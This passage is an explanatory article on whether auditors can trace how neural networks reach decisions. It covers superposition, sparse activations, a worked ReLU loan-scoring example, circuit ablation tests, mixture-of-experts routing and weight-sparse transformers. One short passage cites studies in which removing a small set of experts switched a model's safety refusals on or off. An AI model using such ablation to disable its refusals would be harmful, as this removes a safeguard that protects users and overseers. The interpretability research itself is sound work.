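# Sparse activation and causal traceability: can auditors reconstruct the path a neural network took to a decision?

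## What a path through a network is, and what an auditor wants from it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or the start of a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers it multiplies by, starting from random ones and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. Even if the network works very well, the people who built it usually can't explain why it approved one applicant and refused the next.

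Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the computation that produces them. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to account for a network's decision, would like this research to deliver a path, which is the sequence of steps from particular inputs through particular internal units to the output. A trace is a record of the units and connections that supposedly produced one output. A circuit is a subset of the network that researchers claim carries out a behaviour, either on one input or on a whole task.

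A few lines of code can save every number a network computes in a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that this is unusual for a science, because the observations are exact, the experiments repeat perfectly, and the researcher can change any value at any moment. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell. Yet researchers with all this access still don't understand how the network works.

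In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that trained networks are hard to understand because their descriptions are so long. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody could explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet following three rules is enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks with broad human-like abilities would resemble Go. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) stated more directly that language models have hundreds of billions of connections, so any precise explanation of their behaviour would be too complex for a human to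 follow.

Both arguments concern explaining everything a network can do. An auditor usually needs to explain one output or one kind of output, and the part of the network that produces it could be small even if no one will ever understand the whole network. The auditor has to find out case by case whether that part is small.

Testing a network only from the outside cannot always reveal its mechanism, however many inputs an auditor tries. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example. It compares a recurrent network of four noisy units, which feed back into one another, with a chain in which signals only travel forward. The two differ on a measure of how integrated a system is (0.28 bits against 0), but their behavior is identical on every input when the experimenter reads the output, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior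 unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A partial recording is not always enough, though. If one of the four units goes unrecorded, mechanisms that differ by as much as 1.13 bits on the same measure can produce identical data.

### Units, weights and the residual stream

A network consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, one per connection, and adds up the products, often with a constant. It then applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

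Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads from that list and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers added. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer is a bank of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. A last step turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

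Because layers only add to the stream, "path" can have an exact meaning, at least in a very small model. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the formula for a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layer. The result was a sum in which each term is one route from the input tokens to the output scores. One route bypasses the attention layer and can capture only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

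Paths are harder to trace in larger models. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions, the entries in the list. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

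### Why a unit's name is hard to find

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor whose complete log shows that neuron 4,017 was active may still not know which of those things was present. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions neurons in image models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some of that failure may be GPT-4's, but the share, under 2%, is very low. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), reports that attention heads are polysemantic too.

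The most commonly suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the smallest possible case, two concepts stored in one number. Let f1 be 1 when the first concept is present and 0 otherwise, let f2 do the same for the second, and store only h = f1 − f2. If h is 1, only the first concept was present, and if h is −1, only the second was. If both were present, h is 0, the same as if neither was. When each concept occurs independently with a small probability p, both occur together with probability p², which is smaller still, so training can favor this kind of storage when concepts are rare. An auditor who finds a 0 in the log can't tell from that entry whether both concepts were present or neither was.

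A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, however. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts are each stored on their own neuron, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but there is still one dimension per concept, and rotating back recovers everything. An auditor can separate rotated concepts by looking along other directions in the same space. But when there are more concepts than dimensions, no choice of axes gives each concept its own, and the auditor needs a description with more parts than the layer has units.

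### Four ways to make the record easier to follow

People who call a network "sparse" can mean quite different things by it.

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of the units are non-zero on any given input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories with a rule called TopK in its MLP layers. For each token, the rule keeps the eight largest of a layer's 8,192 neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. The eight neurons that stay active may differ from one token to the next.

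In a weight-sparse network, most connection weights are zero, whatever the input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which, at the extreme, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language companion to that paper, contrasts neurons that connect to thousands of others with neurons that have only a few dozen connections each. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity can occur together. The models of Gao and colleagues also have mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four non-zero where it is enforced.

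A mixture of experts (MoE) contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The log shows which experts handled each token. Almost all the weights inside an expert are non-zero, so the network is dense by Gao and colleagues' standard. Researchers disagree about how much the routing helps an auditor. Korznikov and colleagues note that designers use experts to save computation and that the active units inside them remain polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues hope that individual experts could become readable if there are enough of them and few enough are active.

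In a topographic network, each unit has a position on a grid, and training pushes neighbouring units to behave alike. A unit's position therefore carries some information about what it does, though training need not make any units inactive. Sharkey and colleagues mention a closely related method, brain-inspired modular training, which places neurons in a geometric space and encourages connections between nearby neurons.

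None of these designs necessarily solves the naming problem by itself. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to train for readable activations reduce performance and allow superposition to return in another way.

### What to ask of a trace

An auditor who asks what happened inside a network may want to know which parts ran, which parts affected the output, or what those parts represent. A log is enough to identify the parts that ran. To find the parts that affected the output, the auditor has to change something in the network and observe the output, because a unit can be very active while another unit cancels its effect. To learn what a unit represents, the auditor has to examine its behaviour over many inputs.

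An input can greatly change the sum inside a neuron while barely changing the neuron's output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose sum rises to nearly 4 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and falls as low as −7 on text dominated by "is" and "are". This fully describes what moves the sum in both directions. But the sum then goes through GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, which turns −7 into practically nothing and −2, the neuron's average, into about −0.05. The large drop below the average can therefore make hardly any difference to what the neuron passes on.

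Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a concept inside a network. The lowest is that the activations carry some statistical information about the concept. A higher one is that intervening on the concept changes behaviour through the proposed pathway. The highest is that the explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it. Evidence for a low-level claim does not establish the highest one, because a network can hold information that it never uses.

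For a trace to be of use in an audit, it should meet four demands.

It should be short enough for a person to check. In the model of Korznikov and colleagues, which has 40,960 MLP neurons, eleven suffice to keep 95% of the probability of the word "eat" after a sentence about hungry Jack looking for something to. (The attention layers keep running throughout, so eleven neurons are not the whole of the computation.)

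The path should be readable, so that each part has a meaning the auditor can state and dispute. A path of eleven polysemantic neurons would be short, but an auditor would learn very little from it.

The path should be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the unaltered model performed. An explanation can arrive at the model's answer by steps the model never took, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps to match as well as the output.

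The path should also hold for related inputs. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made one particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems, and place mechanistic interpretability with the latter. An auditor starts with a single decision but has to look beyond it, because a path that holds for one applicant and fails for a nearly identical one explains little. Gao and colleagues give a good example of a path that held for other inputs. They found that one of their models judged how deeply a Python list was nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing bracket, and the full model did make this mistake when they tested it on long lists.

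These demands conflict because a complete log of the forward pass is perfectly faithful but practically unreadable, and most ways of shortening it risk omitting something that mattered.

Researchers test for this by ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. Korznikov and colleagues use zero, while Gao and colleagues set the activation to its average over the training text.

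In a sufficiency test, the researcher keeps only the claimed path, ablates the rest of the network, and checks whether the network still produces the output. Korznikov and colleagues divide the probability that the stripped network assigns to the expected word by the probability that the full network assigns to it. Like many others, they call this ratio "faithfulness", but a trace has to do more than pass this test to be faithful in the sense above.

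In a necessity test, the researcher ablates only the claimed path and checks whether the output is lost. The score is the same ratio, computed for the network without the path, so 0 is ideal. Korznikov and colleagues call this score "completeness".

The eleven neurons for "eat" score 0.95 on sufficiency and 0.2 on necessity. So without them, the model still assigns the word about a fifth of its former probability, through some other path.

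### A loan score with four hidden units

All of this is easier to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. Here is an invented one that scores loan applications. It takes an income x1 and a debt x2, computes four hidden units from them, and adds up the results:

score = 2·h1 + h2 − h3 − 3·h4

The lender approves any application that scores above 1.5. One applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 1.

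| Unit | Formula | Activation | Weight in the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 2 | +4 |
| h2 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 4 | 1 | +4 |
| h3 | ReLU(2·x2 + 2) | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| h4 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 4, so the lender approves the loan. This short log covers the full forward pass. Three units ran, and as long as the same three stay on, the score is a linear formula in income and debt. Most of the units are easy to name. Unit h1 is the income left over after the debt, h3 grows with the debt, and h4 is the shortfall when debt exceeds income. Unit h2 is the sum of income and debt, and it is odd that a higher sum counts in the applicant's favor.

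Auditors could disagree about which units form the path to the approval. One might name h1, since it contributes exactly the final score and h2 and h3 cancel. Another might name h2, which also contributes exactly 4, and let h1 and h3 cancel. A third might list h1 and h2 as reasons for the loan and h3 as a reason against. A more careful auditor might also include h4, since the applicant avoided its heavy penalty only because h4 stayed at zero. All four readings are consistent with the table, so auditors will have to switch units off to choose between them.

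## Recording which neurons and experts were active

Before switching anything off, the auditor can use the log of which units were on to derive an exact formula for the output of a ReLU network. Once the auditor knows which sums ReLU let through and which it set to zero, the remaining calculation is only multiplication and addition.

For the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, h1, h2 and h3 were on and h4 was off. Writing out the sum inside each active unit gives

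score = 2·(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − (2·x2 + 2) = 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 2

This comes to 4, as it should. It also explains h2, which on its own seems to add points for debt. Raising the debt by 1 adds one point through h2 but removes two through h1 and two through h3, so the applicant loses three points overall.

The formula stops holding when a unit switches on or off. Unit h1 is on only while income exceeds debt, h2 only while the two add up to more than zero, and h3 only while debt is above −1. Real applicants can't have negative income or debt, so only the condition on h1 matters for them. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 3. Then h1 is 0, h2 is 5, h3 is 8 and h4 is 1, so the score is 5 − 8 − 3 = −6, but the old formula gives −5. When debt exceeds income, the correct formula is 4·x1 − 4·x2 − 2. The two formulas agree only where income equals debt.

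The second applicant also shows why the explanation of the first applicant's approval must include h4, even though h4 contributed nothing to that score. An auditor who deleted h4 and kept the three units that were active for the first applicant would compute 5 − 8 = −3 for the second, which wrongly omits h4's penalty. The first applicant's formula holds only while h4 stays off and the other three units stay on. With both formulas, the auditor can state the lender's full rule. Applicants whose debt exceeds their income score at most −2, and everyone else needs an income that exceeds their debt by more than about 1.17 for approval.

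*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) turns this into a general method called OpenBox, which records the state of every hidden neuron and computes a formula mathematically equivalent to the network. This works for networks of any depth because each layer is a linear function once the states are fixed, and a chain of linear functions is itself linear. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) defines an activation pattern as an on-or-off mark for every neuron. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) explains that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

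An exact formula still doesn't identify the path through the network, because it describes how the inputs affect the score and leaves out the hidden units. The auditors who disagreed over whether h1 or h2 was responsible for the approval would all accept 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 2. The region of inputs where the formula holds can also be very small. Every neuron adds a condition, so in a layer of thousands, a slight change to the input may switch one on or off and change the formula. In a transformer, the formula covers only one MLP layer at a time, because the attention heads recompute for each input how much information to move from one token to another.

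### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is among the most favourable cases yet built for this kind of log. It has five layers with eight active MLP neurons each, so the log for one token holds 40 pairs of neuron index and activation. Each active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so these pairs and the trained weights are enough to reproduce exactly what the MLP layers added for that token. At one token per word, a ten-word prompt needs 400 pairs.

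Because the TopK rule comes after ReLU, a neuron can be inactive here either because its sum was negative or because eight others were stronger. The log does not distinguish the ninth-strongest neuron from one whose sum was negative, so an auditor who wants to know how close the active set was to changing also has to save the activations that TopK discarded.

A short log is useful only if the auditor can tell what the neurons in it respond to. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly chosen neurons. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly and wrote a description. Using only that description, it then tried to pick out the ten of 20 new passages on which the neuron fired. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Sparse Transformer's neurons averaged 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with about the same prediction error. A dense model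 with as many neurons as the Sparse Transformer reached 0.667, so the improvement comes from the sparsity, not the extra width.

Some of the neurons are very specific. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises. But the test overrepresents strong activations, because it sampled the passages on which a neuron fired in proportion to how strongly it fired. The names fit weak activations less well. For example, one neuron in the fourth layer fires hardest on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about a tenth of its peak, it also fires on the word "that" in a sentence about a princess who hears that her brother is tired. An auditor should therefore read the activation as well as the neuron's index, and trust the name less when the activation is low.

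Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a sparse layer with 8,192 neurons by training an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron mixed body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time after "upon". A log entry for that neuron would have given an auditor almost no information, even though the dense layer did nearly the same job as the sparse one.

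### From forty neurons to a circuit

After the sentence about hungry Jack, the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98, and the eleven-neuron circuit behind that prediction shows how readable a path can be. Some of the neurons are in the first layer and fire on the prompt's last words, "for", "something" and "to". Others, in the first two layers, respond to a hungry character and to a named one. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs in general and "eat" in particular. When Korznikov and colleagues forced the hunger neuron to a large negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative value on its own, so this confirms which words the neuron promotes but doesn't show how much it mattered on this prompt. The fivefold drop in the necessity test is better evidence of that, since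 removing eleven random neurons left the probability practically unchanged.

They repeated the search on 15 further prompts in the same style. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the expected word's probability, and the median size was 12. The exception was a prompt about wrapping a gift in something colourful and shiny, where the expected word was "paper". The prompt for "door" needed 49 neurons. The model gave the expected word a probability of at least 0.8 on every prompt, so the results don't cover cases where the probability was split between several words, which may well be the cases an auditor cares about most.

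Small circuits that pass the sufficiency test can still fail the necessity test badly, as these four examples from the 16 prompts show.

| Expected word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of its probability | Share of its probability left when those neurons are removed |
|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 0.01 |
| eat | 11 | 0.20 |
| read | 10 | 0.60 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 |

For "cry", the circuit seems to be the only route to the word. For "mirror", three neurons are enough to produce the word, but removing them has little effect. Removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never reduced the probability of "mirror" or "read" to a fifth of its original value. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same word. An auditor who reported the three neurons as the reason for "mirror" would therefore name only one of several sufficient causes.

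For "chase", by contrast, a circuit of 20 neurons gave the word 1.11 times the full model's probability. Some of the neurons left out of the circuit had lowered the word's probability, much as h3 counts against the loan, and a path that lists only the supporting neurons omits them.

The log narrows the search for these circuits to the neurons that fired, but it can't identify the circuits by itself, because many of those neurons had no effect on the expected word. To find the circuits, Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect on that word and used beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step. The attention layers, which stay dense and intact in every test, carry the information about Jack's hunger from an early word to the last one. The circuit can therefore show that a hunger neuron mattered without showing how its signal reached the end of the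 sentence.

### What the sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, covering seven widths and five settings of the TopK rule (one of them with no limit at all). They fitted the prediction error on unseen text with the formula

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of active neurons per layer and M is the width of the layer divided by 256. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider wins that back. The total cost is larger, because the dense model with a similar loss has 1,024 neurons per layer where the sparse one has 8,192. Widening also has a limit. At the greatest width and strongest sparsity, 22.9% of the neurons almost never fired.

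The fit is good, but it covers five-layer models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. These 35 models don't show whether the tradeoff would be as favorable in a model that needs legal or medical knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues say that networks of this size can't represent abstract reasoning.

They chose a hard limit partly because of an earlier attempt at a soft one. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and a larger team replaced the usual activation rule with one that makes strongly active neurons damp weaker ones without setting them to zero. Average activity fell, but the team warned that the small activations might still carry the remaining concepts. TopK sets every neuron outside the chosen eight to zero, so everything the layer passes on goes through neurons that appear in the log.

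### How a router picks experts

No large deployed model is known to use a TopK rule this strict on its neurons. Large models get their sparsity from a mixture of experts instead, which *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the dominant choice for scaling language models. Developers adopted it to save computation, and the log of active experts is a by-product.

In each MoE layer, the router holds one list of numbers for every expert. It multiplies each list with the token's current values from the residual stream and adds up the products, which gives one score per expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The router keeps the k experts with the largest shares, and the layer's output is

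y = g1·E1(x) + g2·E2(x) + …

where x is the token's values, Ei(x) is the output of expert i, gi is its share, and the sum runs over the chosen experts only. Without further measures, routers tend to send most tokens to a few favourites, so developers usually add a penalty during training that spreads the tokens out.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and its router chooses four experts per layer for each token. A routing log therefore holds 96 pairs of expert numbers and shares per token, or 96,000 pairs for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, so the log can record a very large number of different routes.

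An auditor can be certain from the log that 28 of the 32 experts in every layer contributed nothing to that token, and can set them aside without any experiment (though they may have handled earlier tokens, from which attention then copied information). For the four that ran, Herbst and colleagues point out that a chosen expert may still output a vector close to zero, so its share alone does not measure its influence. They multiply the share by the length of the expert's output vector, so an auditor would need to save that length too.

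The log also leaves out everything inside the experts. Each neuron there typically passes one sum through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by a second sum, so hardly any neuron is exactly zero and auditors can't simply list the active ones. The exact formula from the loan example is therefore not available for the experts.

### Whether neurons inside experts are easier to name

If each neuron inside an expert had a single meaning, an auditor could interpret the four experts that ran by examining their neurons. Herbst and colleagues compared neurons across 12 MoE and dense models, using 58 concepts drawn from grammar, computer code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from only k neurons. In the MoE models, classifiers using one neuron often did nearly as well as those using 64. In the dense models, classifiers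 did much worse with one neuron and caught up only as k grew.

Size does not seem to explain the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion of its seven billion weights on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all seven billion. Models with sparser routing also had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth of its experts on each token, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

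The method favours the MoE models in one respect. Herbst and colleagues reported the best classifier for each concept across all layers and, in MoE models, across all experts, so an MoE model had far more chances to produce a good one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it. The results show that an MoE model probably contains a clean neuron for a given concept. But an auditor starts from the neurons that were active for one decision, and most of those may be far less clean than the best one.

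*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers some independent support. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that single out one particular pair of words. For each pair, they checked whether the example that most strongly activated the best candidate neuron contained that pair. It did for close to 0% of pairs in dense models and 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, an MoE model from Google, so about four out of five pairs still had no neuron of their own in the MoE model. They think MoE models may have an advantage because they have many more neurons, and this effect is hard to separate from that of sparse routing.

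### What experts specialise in

Research groups have long disagreed about whether each expert specializes in a subject. If it does, a log dominated by one expert could mean that the model was drawing on its knowledge of medicine, for example. The developers of Mixtral looked for experts that matched topics and saw no obvious pattern, but other developers reported that texts from different fields use clearly different experts. Another group concluded that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to grammar.

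Herbst and colleagues argue that experts carry out narrow tasks. They collected the 20 passages on which an expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream, had one language model describe what the passages had in common, and had another test the description on new passages. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, one completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one handles the administrative geography of Iran.

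Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. A specialized expert's features should all fall into one group. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. One expert handled both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another handled both medical conditions and electronic components.

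Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such odd combinations. Spices and preprocessor directives rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both without mixing them up, just as two rare concepts can share a single number. Also, if a training batch contains mostly one kind of text, the penalty for uneven use forces the router to scatter that text over many experts. Their method may exaggerate the variety somewhat because it assigned each feature to at most one expert, so a broad feature shared by several related experts could count for only one of them. This is unlikely to explain why they found 11 groups rather than one.

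The two papers disagree mostly because they tested different passages. Half of Herbst and colleagues' test passages were ones that activated the expert most strongly, so a scorer who answered "yes" every time would have reached an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues drew passages from the expert's ordinary range of activations and made 15% of them positive, so the same scorer would have reached only 0.26. Under these conditions, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of the experts scored exactly zero. A description such as "closes LaTeX brackets" may therefore be accurate for an expert's strongest activations but miss most of what the expert does otherwise. An auditor who finds the expert in a log has no reason to assume that the token activated it that strongly.

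Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which list several functions for each expert, did better, at 0.49 and 0.60. On gpt-oss-20b, when such a description implied that the expert had run, it was right just under half the time. This is well above the 15% expected by chance, but too unreliable for an audit report.

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether an expert contributes to the words its label predicts. They wrote new sentences from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and calculated how much each expert had pushed the model towards the expected word. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place among the top eight means little more than that the expert ran. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an expert with an even share of the tokens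 would not run in 87.5% of them. The experiment does show that the labels predicted fairly well which new sentences would reach the expert, but it is weak evidence about what caused the output because it did not remove any experts.

### Experts that run on everything

Part of a routing log may hardly depend on the subject of the input. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the routing of three models on exam questions from nine fields, including mathematics, law and biology. In the layers the paper presents in detail, two to five experts took 30% to 70% of the total routing weight across all the fields. The models repeatedly sent common words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" to these experts, and spread technical terms over many others. Some of the overlap between fields may be due to recording the routing at the last token of each question, since exam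 questions tend to end alike.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed these experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers they highlight, and in more than a third of cases the model gave no answer. These experts are clearly important to the model, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the result with removing other experts. Removing any experts that carry half of a layer's routing weight would probably do great damage, whatever their function. For an auditor, the more useful finding is that the experts with the most routing weight in the log can be the least informative about a particular decision.

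Other experiments do connect experts to specific behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which removing a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off, and in which half of the experts could be removed without much loss on code generation. They accept these results and dispute only a common interpretation of them. An expert involved in refusals, or in processing Spanish, may also be involved in many other tasks, so its presence in a log does not show that the model was refusing a request.

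### Why the router chose them

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why the pattern is hard to interpret. Let P be the router's table of weights, and let h and h′ be the residual-stream values of two tokens when they reach the router. The tokens' scores are P·h and P·h′, which differ by P·(h − h′). If the two tokens have nearly the same values, this difference is small and they go to nearly the same experts. Tokens with different values can also go to the same experts, because P reduces a long list of values to one score per expert and ignores any difference that doesn't affect those scores. The choice of experts is therefore a rough summary of the residual stream, and an auditor who wants to explain the choice still has to explain the stream.

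Their experiments show that this summary can reflect how a text was written about as much as its subject matter. They ran solutions by 60 models to 30 competition math problems through three MoE models and recorded which experts each solution activated. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems.

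An auditor who logs the active experts only while the model reads an application would miss the experts that shaped the decision letter. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The experts used for the two texts diverged only once the model began to write its answer. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept just 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model predicted prompts almost as well as before but was much worse at predicting the answers.

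Labels based on single words have a similar problem. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, much the same experts were active for the word "apple" whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers as context had more influence. A log entry from an early layer may therefore provide some information about the word, but one from a late layer depends on all the text up to that point.

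Routing logs still contain a lot of information. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security researchers who treat expert choices as a leak that could let an outsider learn about a user's text. A company that stores routing logs for its auditors should probably protect them as it protects the conversations themselves. But inferring the text from the logs doesn't explain what the model did with it.

### Models with experts made to be read

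If experts have several jobs because there are too few of them, a designer can add more. Monet, a 2025 design by Park and colleagues, uses far more experts than usual, and Lasy and colleagues report that its routing becomes easier to interpret as the number grows. MoE-X, also from 2025, adds constraints meant to make the experts' roles interpretable. Lasy and colleagues find MoE-X's routing only somewhat interpretable and object that it needs too many experts to use computing power efficiently. Developers who choose their designs for performance will have little reason to add that many experts.

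*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) goes further and shrinks each expert until it can write only multiples of one fixed vector. Its router compares a token with a central point for each expert, and the table of these points shows directly what each expert is for. The paper calls such experts monosemantic by construction, but reports that only 15% of them specialise in one recognisable category, such as time, geography or finance. Because its output vector is fixed, an expert always pushes in the same direction, but more than one kind of input may activate it, and a person may not be able to say what the direction means.

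An expert this small is hardly different from a neuron, and a router that picks a few of them does much the same job as the TopK rule in the Sparse Transformer. A log of active experts is then much like a log of active neurons. With smaller units, an auditor can learn more about what the network computed from a record of which ones ran, but the network needs more of them.

When experts are of the usual size, knowing which ones ran is far from enough to explain a decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the log shows that an expert that handles both medical conditions and electronic components was active in one of the late layers. The auditor can't tell from the log whether the model took the applicant's health into account, because the entry would look the same if the applicant had only said that he repairs circuit boards. To find out, the auditor would have to locate the part of the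 expert that responds to illness, switch it off, and see whether the model still refuses the loan.

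## Networks trained with few connections

Suppose the auditor has found a neuron that responds to illness and wants to know what turned it on. In an ordinary network, that neuron is connected to every entry in the residual stream, often thousands, and nearly every connection adds something to its sum. The auditor can calculate each contribution from the log and the trained weights, but nobody could make sense of so many. If the neuron had only ten incoming connections, the auditor could look at all of them.

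Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers to make this possible. They published the work in November 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026.

### Deleting small weights during training

The models are small transformers trained on Python code, most with eight layers. An ordinary training step slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the prediction error. After each step, Gao and colleagues also keep the weights furthest from zero in every weight matrix, which is the table of connections between two sets of units, and set the rest to exactly zero. At the strictest setting, about a thousand entries remain nonzero in a matrix of a million.

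A deleted weight can return at the next step, because training still calculates an update for each zero weight. If the update makes the weight one of the largest in its matrix, it stays and another one is deleted. Training starts with no weights deleted and gradually tightens the limit on non-zero weights, usually reaching the final level halfway through. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, which reduces the number of neurons that permanently stop activating.

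The milder limit on activations works the same way, keeping the quarter with the largest magnitude. This is far looser than the Sparse Transformer's TopK rule, and Gao and colleagues found that making it much stricter worsened the tradeoff between prediction and readability.

The model deliberately keeps one dense part, a table that adds a fixed number to the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to memorise which tokens tend to follow which. An auditor can see what the table adds by looking up the current token's row.

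Because the rule fixes only the number of non-zero weights, a designer can widen the network without adding connections. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits. At a fixed width, deleting more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

### Cutting the model down to one task

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. Another is to continue the first line of a loop with "in" or a colon, depending on whether the loop began with "for" or "while".

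In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one of the numbers it computes for each token), or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one entry and writes to one entry, therefore has three nodes and two edges.

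With thousands of nodes, nobody can try every subset, so the search gives each node a switch. Behind each switch is an adjustable number, and the node is on when that number is positive. The model's own weights stay fixed while a training procedure adjusts the switches to reduce

task loss + c · (number of nodes left on)

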